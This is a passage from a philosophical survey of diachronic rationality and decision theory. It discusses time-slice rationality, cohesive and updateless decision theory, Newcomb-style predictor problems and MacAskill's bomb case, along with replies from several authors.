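According to Hedden, only decisions meet all three conditions, so a person's options at a given time are the decisions she can make then. She can decide to wade across, and she can decide on a whole sequence of acts, but the sequence itself isn't an option. Saying that the nobleman ought not to make both gifts is therefore a category mistake. We have to ask whether he made any decision he ought not to have made, and the answer depends on what he believed.

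Suppose that at 20 he believes he will carry out whatever he decides now. The best decision is then to sign and never give to the right, which is worth 8 to him. If he decides only to sign and leaves the other question for later, he decides irrationally.

But suppose he makes the best decision, expecting to keep to it, and reconsiders at 60. Given his new values, he then rightly decides to give. Or suppose he believes at 20 that nothing he decides now will affect what he does at 60. He rightly signs, and at 60 he rightly gives. In both cases he ends up with −4 without making a decision he ought not to have made, so the second premise is false.

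Hedden's account also conflicts with cohesive decision theory over people who doubt their willpower. His example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write an article. The best outcome is to accept and write it, and the worst is to accept and not write it. The professor believes he won't write it if he accepts. Hedden thinks he ought to decide to decline. Under cohesive decision theory, he ought to accept, just as the alcoholic ought to go to the bar. If the professor is right about himself, Hedden's advice is clearly better.

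Hedden allows that the professor might still be open to criticism for being unable to control his later self, if weakness of will is a failure of rationality. But Arntzenius and colleagues, in a passage that Meacham quotes, deny that being unable to bind oneself is a deficiency.

Hedden can reject the No Way Out argument without defending every preference that leads to tragedy. He sketches a separate argument against intransitive preferences, loosely based on work by Niko Kolodny. Reasons support a preference only if there is more reason to want the preferred thing than the other. If there is more reason to want apple pie than blueberry, and more reason to want blueberry than cherry, there can't also be more reason to want cherry than apple. So the pattern alone shows that reasons don't support all three preferences. This argument doesn't apply to Eve, so those who excuse her can use it to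 criticize the tea drinker without mentioning the tea drinker's losses.

### Time-slice rationality

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), extends this approach from decisions to rationality in general. He argues that, when we evaluate rationality, the relation between two time-slices of the same person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of different people. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), quotes the view's two claims. Synchronicity is the claim that what attitudes a person ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on her attitudes at other times. Impartiality is the claim that her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

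One reason to think a person doesn't answer to her earlier plans is internalism, the idea that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's perspective. A person's current perspective consists of her present mental states. If she has forgotten a plan, it isn't part of her perspective, so it would be odd to criticize her for ignoring it.

The other ground comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty and Righty, in different cities. It is unclear whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can know what Lefty ought to believe from Lefty's present evidence alone, without settling this question. A rule like conditionalization tells people to revise their own earlier credences, so to apply it to Lefty we would first have to decide whether the woman's credences count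 as Lefty's.

One could reply that what matters is psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with the woman whether or not they are the same person as her. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees while conditionalization doesn't, and that it is unclear why continuity should matter to rationality at all.

If rationality requires nothing across time, we need some other explanation of why people shouldn't change their minds at random. Hedden appeals to Evidential Uniqueness, the claim that a person's evidence allows only one rational set of credences. If that is true, someone who is rational at each moment will keep much the same credences while her evidence stays much the same.

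Time-slice rationality supports the verdict of Arntzenius and colleagues on people who can't bind themselves. They described two friends who each pay for a swap in the ticket game and together lose two cents. Neither friend is irrational, and the two don't combine into a third person who is. On Hedden's view, the same is true of the player who makes both swaps herself. Likewise, if the infinite line of advisors in the cubicles did nothing wrong, neither did Eve.

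The view gives her a reason to bind herself if she can, because making a binding decision is an option she has now. If she can't, the plan that was best at the start has no authority over her when Satan offers the next piece. She may take account of it as she would a stranger's plan, for instance because it helps her predict what will happen.

### An earlier self as another agent

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless decision theory. A person mostly keeps her values when she learns something, but her evidence changes, so DiGiovanni treats her earlier and later selves as two decision-makers. If their choices together guarantee a loss, neither self could fully control the combination.

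Suppose a woman thinks in advance about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and intends to leave the $1,000. If she can bind her later self, she should, and DiGiovanni points out that this doesn't require an updateless theory. But an intention alone neither forces nor obliges her later self to leave the money, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

We rely on intentions all the time. DiGiovanni replies that usually either nothing relevant has changed by the time we act on them, or the earlier effort has changed what we want. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home. It is harder to imagine someone looking at both full boxes and feeling worse about taking the extra $1,000.

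DiGiovanni also discusses Joe Carlsmith's question about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm in the city unless she paid the driver, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, doesn't just burn $5 when she finds you safe in the city and a harmless driver demands it.

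The comparison leaves out the driver's forecast. The driver rescued the hitchhiker because the driver expected her to pay once in the city. In a matching case, the driver would have rescued you because the driver expected your mother to burn the $5. Whether she should then burn it seems just as disputable as whether the hitchhiker should pay.

The point about intentions is a good objection to McClennen, who thinks a resolution can make it rational to leave the $1,000. It doesn't affect Meacham's theory, which requires neither a resolution nor an intention. Updateless decision theorists also don't have to deny that a person's earlier and later selves are different agents. The two copies in Dai's problem are different agents, but each still does its part in the best joint policy. So we could use the comparison between time-slices and other people to argue that time-slices should coordinate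 as the copies do, rather than each doing what looks best to it.

DiGiovanni's stronger objection is that the policy of leaving the $1,000 makes the most money only as judged by a prior that is uncertain about the boxes. The woman looking at the million isn't uncertain, so insisting that she use that prior assumes that updatelessness is right. That is true, but it would equally assume that updatelessness is wrong to insist that she use her present credences. DiGiovanni replies that winning must mean winning from the agent's own perspective. An updateless theorist would answer that the woman wants as much money as possible and that agents like her get more by leaving the $1,000.

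### Whether only decisions can be options

Hedden's reply to the No Way Out argument depends on his account of options, and Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that this account would leave us with no options at all. There could be someone in exactly your mental state whom a bus is about to kill. Even a decision takes a moment, and she will die before she can make one, so she has no options. But on Hedden's third condition, people in the same mental state have the same options, so you have none either.

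Koon responds by giving up the third condition. Without it, there is little reason to think that only decisions can be options, since we know which simple movements we can make about as well as we know which decisions we can make. Koon proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest bodily and mental movements that a person can control over a short interval.

This is a serious problem for Hedden's argument, but less so for its conclusion. The nobleman's two gifts are 40 years apart, so making both isn't a short combination of movements. Koon allows longer courses of action to count as options if a person is resolute enough and her surroundings are stable. But someone that resolute can more or less bind herself, and everyone agrees that she has no excuse for the loss. The second premise has to hold for people who can't bind themselves, and on Koon's account a long sequence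 isn't an option for them.

### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski rejects the inference from Synchronicity to the conclusion that rationality requires nothing across time. Something can happen over an interval without happening at any instant in it. Zeno overlooked this when he argued that an arrow never moves because it doesn't move at any instant. Similarly, people can disobey the order "Don't move!" even though nobody can disobey it at a single instant. Podgorski thinks that some requirements of rationality apply to processes that take time, such as reasoning, even if what we should believe at each moment depends only on our mental states at that moment.

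In Podgorski's main example, a friend named Minnie promises to come to your party. She loves to break promises, except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month, which she superstitiously keeps. You know all this, and you know that today is the thirteenth, so you start to form the belief that she will come. You forget the date at the very moment you finish forming the belief. Your evidence at that moment suggests that she won't come. But Podgorski thinks it was rational to form the belief, because you did so in response to the evidence you had while reasoning.

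Hedden answered that he found the examples unconvincing. He conceded that there may be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from requirements on what we believe at particular times. On this account, a way of reasoning is good only to the extent that it tends to give us the attitudes we ought to have at each moment.

Even if Podgorski is right and Hedden's concession is too small, it is unclear how much this helps people who want to give plans authority. Podgorski's processes are patterns of mental states in which earlier states cause later ones. Making a plan and carrying it out can be such a process, so the idea might help Bratman or McClennen. But a woman who first hears of the predictor when she sees the million has never thought about the plan to leave the $1,000. No process connects her to that plan, so a requirement on processes can't give the plan authority.

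### Why changing course looks irrational

Many people still find it obvious that rationality requires some consistency over time. A review of Hedden's 2015 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Capricious Carrie, a student who wants a degree but never finishes because she keeps changing her mind about what to study. Hedden wants to count her as irrational. But on any given day she wants to study one particular subject, which is a good way to get a degree, so it is hard to find a time-slice of her that is at fault. The reviewer suggests that she might lack decisiveness rather than rationality.

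Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers an explanation of such intuitions compatible with Hedden's view. Doody compares two game shows. In the first, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. A moment later you change your mind and take box A, leaving the voucher behind. In the second show, you want a holiday on a dude ranch, and a die roll has given box B a 5/6 chance of containing it. You put the voucher in box B, learn that the ranch holiday is in box A, and take box A.

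In both shows, you could have had the holiday you ended up with and the voucher too, and each choice can be rational when you make it. In the first show, for instance, putting the voucher in box B makes sense if you think the chance that you will come to prefer skiing is at most 1/2. But only your behavior in the first show seems irrational.

Doody attributes the difference to what you could have hidden. If you had taken box B in the first show, everyone would have assumed that you got what you wanted all along. In the second, the audience knows about the die and can tell that you were unlucky whichever box you take. Doody argues that people need to look like reliable partners, and that social evolution has therefore given us a desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. Someone with this desire has a reason, at the moment she chooses, to take the box with the voucher.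 If she ignores that reason, she may be irrational at that moment without breaking any rule that applies across time.

The explanation also covers cases where we are more forgiving. Sartre's student may join the army, finish basic training and then go home to his mother. We don't think him foolish, although he would have done better to stay with her from the start. Doody points out that far more than his image is at stake, that months have passed, and that the decision may change what kind of person he is.

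Once Gretel has taken her first bet, the second is worth 1/3 of a dollar to her, but taking it guarantees an overall loss that anyone can see. If not looking foolish is worth more than 1/3 of a dollar to her, she should decline. If she cares only about money, she has no such reason to decline, and Doody would say that we shouldn't fully trust our intuition that she is irrational.

Doody's account is less useful for defending someone who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. If she never announced a plan, taking the money doesn't make any story about her less coherent, and leaving it may look stranger.

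### Whether cohesive decision theory needs a norm across time

Meacham's first formula conflicts with Synchronicity because it can require two people with the same present attitudes to act differently if their initial attitudes differed.

The nobleman's case illustrates the problem with such a requirement. If his values at 20 count as initial, the best strategy is to sign and never give to the right. At 60 he would have to follow that strategy for the sake of politics he has come to detest, and he would end up with −12 rather than −4 by the values he then holds. To defend the requirement, one would have to argue that earlier values have authority over later ones, which contradicts Hedden's view.

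The second formula uses only current credences and current utilities, so it satisfies Synchronicity. But it does not save the nobleman, who signs at 20 and gives at 60 because each act is best by the values he has at the time.

Whether the second formula satisfies Impartiality depends on what we mean by initial credences. If they are the first credences a person ever had, her beliefs about her own past play a role that her beliefs about other people's pasts don't. If they are an objective ur-prior, they have nothing to do with her past. She asks what anyone should believe without evidence, and her answer is part of her present state of mind.

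Hedden's account of options doesn't rule out cohesive decision theory either. The theory scores whole strategies, but it doesn't treat them as things a person can choose. It uses the scores to pick a present act. We could restate it as a rule about which decision to make now.

This version of the theory depends little on an agent's past. In the symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and rewards those who would also have paid after the other result. Suppose Omega asks a robot that has just started up with the result already in its memory. The robot has never made a plan and was never uncertain about the coin, but an ur-prior leaves out the result. If the robot is sure of the right ur-prior and uses the evidential version of the theory, always paying scores $9,900 and never paying scores $0, so it should pay.

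According to DiGiovanni, the argument for updatelessness fails in cases with no earlier self. A person can gain by making her later self updateless, but nobody was ever in a position to gain by making the robot updateless. Since the robot has no earlier self to whom it could owe the payment, a defender of cohesive decision theory has to say that the ur-prior is the right standpoint for judging a present decision, even if nobody ever occupied it. Hedden would judge the decision by the robot's current credences, on which paying only loses $100, but neither Synchronicity nor Impartiality requires him to.

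## Following a plan when it is now known to cost you

Many people unfamiliar with time-slices would also tell the robot to keep its $100. It knows how the coin landed, so they see no point in planning as though it didn't know. Meacham reports that several people raised this complaint about cohesive decision theory, saying that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones.

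One form of the complaint is mistaken. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but who tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He objects that a theory that judges choices by a prior would have her choose avocado. Suppose her initial credence that she would prefer avocado was 0.7, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. By that prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1. If she follows the second plan, she chooses hummus. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, gave essentially this answer in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Meacham can give it too, because his strategies assign acts to decision problems, which include the agent's current credences.

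The complaint has more force against paying Omega, where a plan's score depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Meacham again replies that anyone who makes the complaint is either begging the question by assuming standard decision theory or asking for a reason to accept cohesive decision theory. He thinks we have such a reason to the extent that the theory's prescriptions are intuitively correct.

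Critics can avoid this charge of begging the question by appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle in MacAskill's essay. According to this principle, someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would get her should choose the act that gets her the most. It doesn't mention expected utility, and evidential and causal decision theorists both accept its verdicts. MacAskill allows that a careful Bayesian may never be completely certain of an empirical fact, but thinks a similar principle would cover near certainty.

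Cohesive decision theory violates the principle whenever it tells someone to leave a visible $1,000 in a box, or to pay the driver once she is safe in the city. Its defenders can therefore say that the principle only generalizes verdicts they already reject. The second part of Meacham's reply makes the dispute depend on our judgments about cases, and MacAskill has a case in which following the plan looks much worse than losing $1,000.

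### A bomb in the left box

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted she would take Right. It left a note telling her that it had predicted Right. The predictor errs once in 10^24 predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

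Suppose the predictor forecast what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left. Let D be how bad burning to death is for her, in dollars. She has four plans.

| If Left contains a bomb | If Left is empty | Chance of a bomb | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | 10^−24 | 10^−24 × D |
| Take Left | Take Right | 10^−24 | 10^−24 × D + (1 − 10^−24) × 100 |
| Take Right | Take Left | 1 − 10^−24 | (1 − 10^−24) × 100 |
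| Take Right | Take Right | 1 − 10^−24 | 100 |

Only the plans in the first and third rows can be best. Always taking Left is better if 10^−24 × D is less than (1 − 10^−24) × 100, that is, if D is less than 10^26 − 100. For the initially best plan to be taking Right on seeing the bomb, death would have to be as bad as losing about 10^26 dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

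Hardly anyone acts as if her life were worth that much. Someone who would accept a one in a million risk of death to save $100 values her life at no more than $100 million. If D is $100 million, planning to take Left is best with any predictor that errs less than about once in a million predictions. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the extreme reliability of the predictor in the example.

The evidential version of cohesive decision theory therefore recommends that the agent take Left and burn. Functional decision theory, which MacAskill is criticizing, also recommends Left, because the predictor ran the agent's own decision procedure. The causal version of cohesive decision theory recommends Left too if her initial standpoint comes before the prediction. If the predictor died before she was born, her strategy can't affect whether there is a bomb, so the causal version recommends paying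 the $100.

MacAskill finds taking Left much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of evidential or causal decision theory. Since Meacham wants to judge theories by such intuitions, he must count this heavily against the versions of cohesive decision theory that recommend it. He could reply that standard decision theory also has terrible results, such as Eve's expulsion and the hitchhiker's death in the desert. But the hitchhiker who has reached the city is alive because she was willing to pay. The agent looking at the bomb has gained nothing from being willing to take Left, because this is the one case in 10^24 in which her willingness didn't keep the bomb away.

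Gauthier's later view captures the difference, because he thinks a person should carry out a commitment only if she will end up better off than if she had never made it. One could apply the same condition to plans nobody made. The hitchhiker would still pay, and the woman looking at the million would still leave the $1,000, but the agent looking at the bomb would take Right, and Omega's victim would keep her $100 after tails. These verdicts probably fit most people's judgments better than Meacham's do. A predictor who knows that the agent in the bomb case would take Right will almost always leave a bomb, but that costs her only $100. The condition is a much bigger drawback in deterrence, because a nation that won't carry out a failed threat can't sincerely make one.

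### What defenders say about the bomb

Demski doesn't find the recommendation bizarre. People who would take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb, and on average they do better than people who would take Right. Demski compares someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now says the bet was irrational.

The comparison supports adopting the plan better than it supports carrying it out. A gambler who has lost can't do anything about it, whereas the agent can still take the other box. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost a good bet and could walk out without paying. Betting was sensible, and perhaps the gambler could only bet because the casino expected her to pay, but showing that she should pay now takes a further argument.

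*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defense of functional decision theory on the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. It argues that, given this connection, taking one box must be the answer to Newcomb's problem. The same connection gives an agent in the bomb case a reason to want to be someone who takes Left. But if she takes Left after seeing the bomb, she is in the rare case where the prediction is wrong. The connection then gives her no reason to take Left, unless she cares about how her procedure does in the cases where the prediction is right.

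### Values tied to one's own situation

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, argued in a comment on MacAskill's essay that one version of the objection works, at least for human beings. The story doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, the theory has no problem, because the agent can plan to take Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. The predictor will then forecast Left and almost never leave a bomb, so her expected loss is 10^−24 × $100. This plan beats always taking Left as long as burning to death is worse than losing $100, so she should take Right when she sees the bomb.

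If the simulated agent sees a bomb, then someone who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about what happens to herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right.

Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and a history has no pointer marking one of the people in it as "me". Under the theory, she therefore has to care about her copies. Meacham's formulas have the same limitation. Dai thinks human values plausibly do include such pointers, and that this may partly explain MacAskill's intuition.

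Another commenter objected that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she hadn't bound herself and that, given her values, it was now rational to take Right. Dai saw no reply unless someone could show that such values are mistaken. Arntzenius and colleagues say much the same about Eve.

The commenter also suggested that she could take Right if, from the moment she sees the bomb, she followed updateless decision theory with a utility function that counts only people who have seen it. Whether this works depends on where we set the zero. Suppose surviving is worth $10 million to her. If we count a survivor who has paid as 10,000,000 − 100, and both a victim of the bomb and anyone who never sees one as 0, planning to take Right scores almost 10 million and planning to take Left scores 0. She would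 choose Right, but partly because this plan makes it likelier that someone will see a bomb and survive. If we instead count only losses, planning to take Right scores about −100 and planning to take Left about −10^−17, so she takes Left and burns. Ordinary expected utility never depends on the zero in this way. Dai replied that the suggestion would replace her selfishness with a different and perhaps alien kind, and that she might want to think for a long time before accepting it.

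Dai's explanation depends on the simulation, but someone else pointed out that a predictor might not need one. Without a simulation, the agent would know that she is real, and most people would still tell her to take Right. Caring about herself rather than her copies can't explain that choice. To explain it, she would have to care more about what happens given what she has seen than about what would have happened otherwise. Someone might refuse to pay Omega because of the same preference. Meacham doesn't think decision theory determines what preferences people ought to have, so it is awkward for him if his theory works only for people without this preference.

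### Judging acts and judging dispositions

MacAskill thinks the two sides may be evaluating different things. Philosophers can evaluate acts, characters, dispositions, rules and ways of making decisions, and a theory may evaluate one of these directly and another only indirectly. Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism, for instance, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the rules.

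A theory can also tell us which acts are right without being a good guide for making decisions. In chess, checkmate wins the game, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose to someone who remembers not to bring out the queen too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the consequences of each lie. MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to ask which procedure would be best for an agent to run, whereas evidential and causal decision theorists ask which acts are right.

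MacAskill proposes global causal decision theory, which evaluates acts, dispositions and everything else by their causal expected utility. On this theory, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act while being a cooperative person is the right way to be, for instance because others can tell what kind of person one is. In the bomb case, the right act is to take Right, even if a disposition to take Left would have been the best one to have before the forecast. On MacAskill's view, taking Left is then an irrational act that comes from a disposition that was rational to have, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

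This would settle the dispute with someone who wanted only to recommend dispositions, but not with Meacham, who also gives a verdict on the act. His theory evaluates strategies directly and uses them to evaluate acts, much as Hooker's uses rules. The agent can't take both boxes, and the evidential version of Meacham's theory disagrees with global causal decision theory about which one she ought to take.

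The distinction between a standard for acts and a procedure for deciding also doesn't remove the original problem of foreseeable losses. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, points out that the distinction helps when people do badly because they *try* to follow a theory, as a utilitarian might by calculating too much. But Eve has all the relevant information, reasons perfectly, and does worse because she *succeeds* in doing what standard decision theory requires at every step.

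Fullhart nevertheless thinks such results are no reason to reject a theory. We take what Fullhart calls the Act Perspective when we ask what to do at one choice point and treat what happens at the others as given. We take the Pattern Perspective when we compare whole combinations of choices. The two perspectives can favor different acts without contradiction, because each involves comparing a different set of options. But a person can act on only one of them, and Fullhart argues that it should always be the Act Perspective.

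Fullhart gives the example of a teenager whose parents will buy her a car if she completes 1,000 chores over the summer and nothing if she misses even one. She would rather do them all and get the car than do none, but she will almost certainly miss at least one. Under cohesive decision theory, she should start on the chores, for the same reason that the alcoholic should go to the bar. Fullhart thinks she should go out on the lake with her friends instead, and is clearly right in this case.

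To explain such cases, Fullhart compares the perspectives to two advisors who share your values, one of whom ignores something you all know, and says you should listen to the other. This is a good objection to a theory that ignores how likely the teenager is to give up. It is less clearly an objection to taking Left, because the agent has only one choice to make and her plan includes an instruction for what to do if she sees a bomb. An advisor who recommends Left knows about the bomb but thinks she should weigh the case in which there is one by how likely it was at the start, while the other advisor thinks she should weigh it by how likely it is now. They disagree about how to use the information, which is what the original complaint was about.

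### Varying the act or the decision theory

We can also state the dispute using Greene's imaginary experiments, which vary either the act or the decision theory. In each experiment, we describe all the agent's beliefs that bear on her decision, imagine a situation in which the objective chances match those beliefs, and work out how well people do on average. This prevents a theory from looking bad merely because someone who followed it had false beliefs.

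We could test acts in the bomb case by taking people who are all looking at a bomb and varying only which box they take. Those who take Left burn to death, and those who take Right lose $100. We could test decision theories by having the predictor examine 10^24 people who follow a theory that recommends Left and another 10^24 who follow one that recommends Right. In the first group, one person on average burns to death and nobody else loses anything. In the second, nearly everyone pays $100, which adds up to about 10^26 dollars. Planning to take Right is therefore best only if preventing one death is worth 10^26 dollars, which is the threshold for D.

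MacAskill objects that which decision theory does best depends on what the world is like. In a world that burned functional decision theorists at the stake, you would hope your daughter followed some other theory. Greene excludes experiments in which people gain or lose because of the theory they follow rather than what it leads them to do. We wouldn't blame a flu treatment for doing worse than a placebo if someone had poisoned all the patients who received it. This exclusion doesn't cover the bomb case, since the predictor responds only to which box the agent would take. But Greene's experiment starts when a person can adopt a decision theory, so the predictor's forecast must come after that point for the experiment to favor a theory that recommends Left.

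Greene prefers to test decision theories, and holds that a rational act is one recommended by a theory that does best in the appropriate experiment. Someone who prefers to test acts will reply that the agent is no longer an average member of the group of 10^24, because she is the one with the bomb.

Sjölander's causal models help explain when the choice of experiment matters. They have separate variables for a person's act and her decision theory, so we can ask what happens if we change either. Suppose people's beliefs are correct wherever their theories use them, and a decision theory affects how well people do only through the acts it recommends. Sjölander proves that, for a single choice, causal decision theory then does at least as well as any theory on which everyone chooses the same act. On these assumptions, judging theories by their results gives no reason to prefer a theory that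 favors worse acts.

A theory that uses more information about the individual can do better still. Sjölander's "personal decision theory" tells each person to maximize her own utility, not the average for people in her situation. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off not smoking. If everyone goes by the average, everyone smokes and 40% choose badly, but nobody would choose badly if everyone knew and acted on her own case. This supports the complaint against Meacham, since it shows how much people can gain by using everything they now know.

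But the result doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem if a person's decision theory influences the forecast, because the theory then affects what she gets other than through her act. The same is true of the bomb case if the predictor's simulation depended on her decision theory. Before the forecast, Sjölander's policymaker, who decides which theory to spread, might well teach people to take Left, but after the forecast the policymaker should teach them to take Right.

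The two experiments can also favor different acts when nobody is predicting anything. In Greene's example, Satan's Apple, Eve is expelled if she follows a theory that always recommends the act with the best effects. Sjölander's result concerns a single choice, so it doesn't cover this example.

### Keeping a commitment

Some defenders of updateless choice now propose that decision theory should determine only which choices are rational, and that a separate theory of commitment should determine what it would have been good to commit oneself to. Everyone agrees that binding oneself can be useful, so on this proposal a person should commit herself, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. If she later sees the bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to that commitment, while admitting that the choice is irrational.

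This would let Arntzenius and colleagues be right about rationality and Meacham right about what to do. Its supporters see cohesive decision theory as the closest academic relative of the updateless view. They think it needlessly repels people by calling burning to death rational. They also say that keeping a commitment feels natural in a way that maximizing a formula doesn't. For example, someone who resolves at night to get up early may get out of bed in the morning because she resolved to.

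But if the general commitment binds her, she has nothing left to decide when she sees the bomb, and Arntzenius and colleagues already accept that she did well to bind herself. If it doesn't bind her, she can still take Right, and she needs a reason not to. Loyalty to her earlier self might be one if she valued it enough, but then it belongs in her utilities, and few people would value it more than their lives. The proposal also doesn't apply to someone who never made the commitment, or to a robot that started up a moment ago, whereas Meacham's theory applies to both.

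### How people get into a problem

Demski's comment on MacAskill's essay also suggests an argument that the two sides are not just answering different questions. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting people into it, which Demski calls a construction. In the bomb case, the construction includes the predictor's forecast and the small chance of an error. We should then judge a decision rule by how well its followers do across the whole construction, not just the part that begins when they see the bomb.

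Updateless decision theorists can make this more precise by requiring constructions to be calibrated. A construction uses a person's decision rule one or more times and produces a history of the world. It is calibrated for a rule if, after each observation, the credence it gives her in a claim matches how often that claim is true among people who follow her rule and have made that observation.

The Smoking Lesion fails this requirement. On the figures used earlier, half of all people have the lesion and 90% of smokers do. But causal decision theorists all smoke, so only half of them have it. If Susan is a causal decision theorist and thinks that smoking shows she probably has the lesion, she is wrong about people like herself. We can't put her into the problem as described without giving her false beliefs, so it is a poor test of her theory.

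Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes the calibration test. Whatever rule the agent follows, the predictor can work out what it recommends on seeing a full box, fill the box or leave it empty accordingly, and then show her the result. If she sees a million dollars, it is there. On average, rules that have her leave the $1,000 earn far more than rules that have her take both boxes. Omega's coin toss passes too, and people who pay do better on average. If we accept calibration as the standard for problems and average results as the standard for rules, we can't say that taking the $1,000 is the best act and leaving it merely the best policy, because the rule that recommends taking it has worse average results, and those are all we are testing.

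Supporters of this argument concede that it has a drawback. In each calibrated construction, some policy does best on average, but to find it an agent needs the probabilities with which the construction starts, and her current credences may not reveal them. The two women with ur-priors of 0.6 and 0.4 agreed about everything they could see and still had to choose differently. Evidential and causal decision theorists never need to know how a situation looked before they learned what they know now. So an updateless theorist can beat them on each construction only if someone supplies the prior. Meacham has the same problem when he has to say whose initial credences count.

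The argument also depends on what we count as calibrated. A predictor who simulates the agent looking at a bomb shows the simulated agent something that may not exist. One could require that nobody, real or simulated, has credences that mislead her about her own situation. An agent who sees a bomb should then allow that she may be simulated. Suppose she would take Left. Her simulation always sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one only once in 10^24 cases. If she counts the two equally, her credence that she is real should be about 10^−24.

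She no longer needs an updateless theory to recommend Left. Suppose she cares about the real agent, whether she is that agent or a simulation. Taking Left has a 10^−24 chance of burning the real agent and otherwise almost certainly saves that agent $100. By her current credences, Left is the better choice unless D is around 10^26 dollars or more. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because she isn't certain what state the world is in. But this stricter requirement changes MacAskill's case, in which she is certain of the bomb, and it doesn't help if the predictor works without a simulation.

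Even the weaker requirement may be too strict for a theory that is supposed to advise people. David Lewis thought that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Someone building an agent can insist on giving it accurate beliefs and can care about how it does on average, and so has good reason to choose a rule that recommends Left. Someone advising a person in front of a bomb has to start from that person's actual beliefs and situation, and so has good reason to recommend Right. Meacham presents decision theory as an account of which acts people ought to perform, so he can't say that he was only describing which rule a builder should choose.
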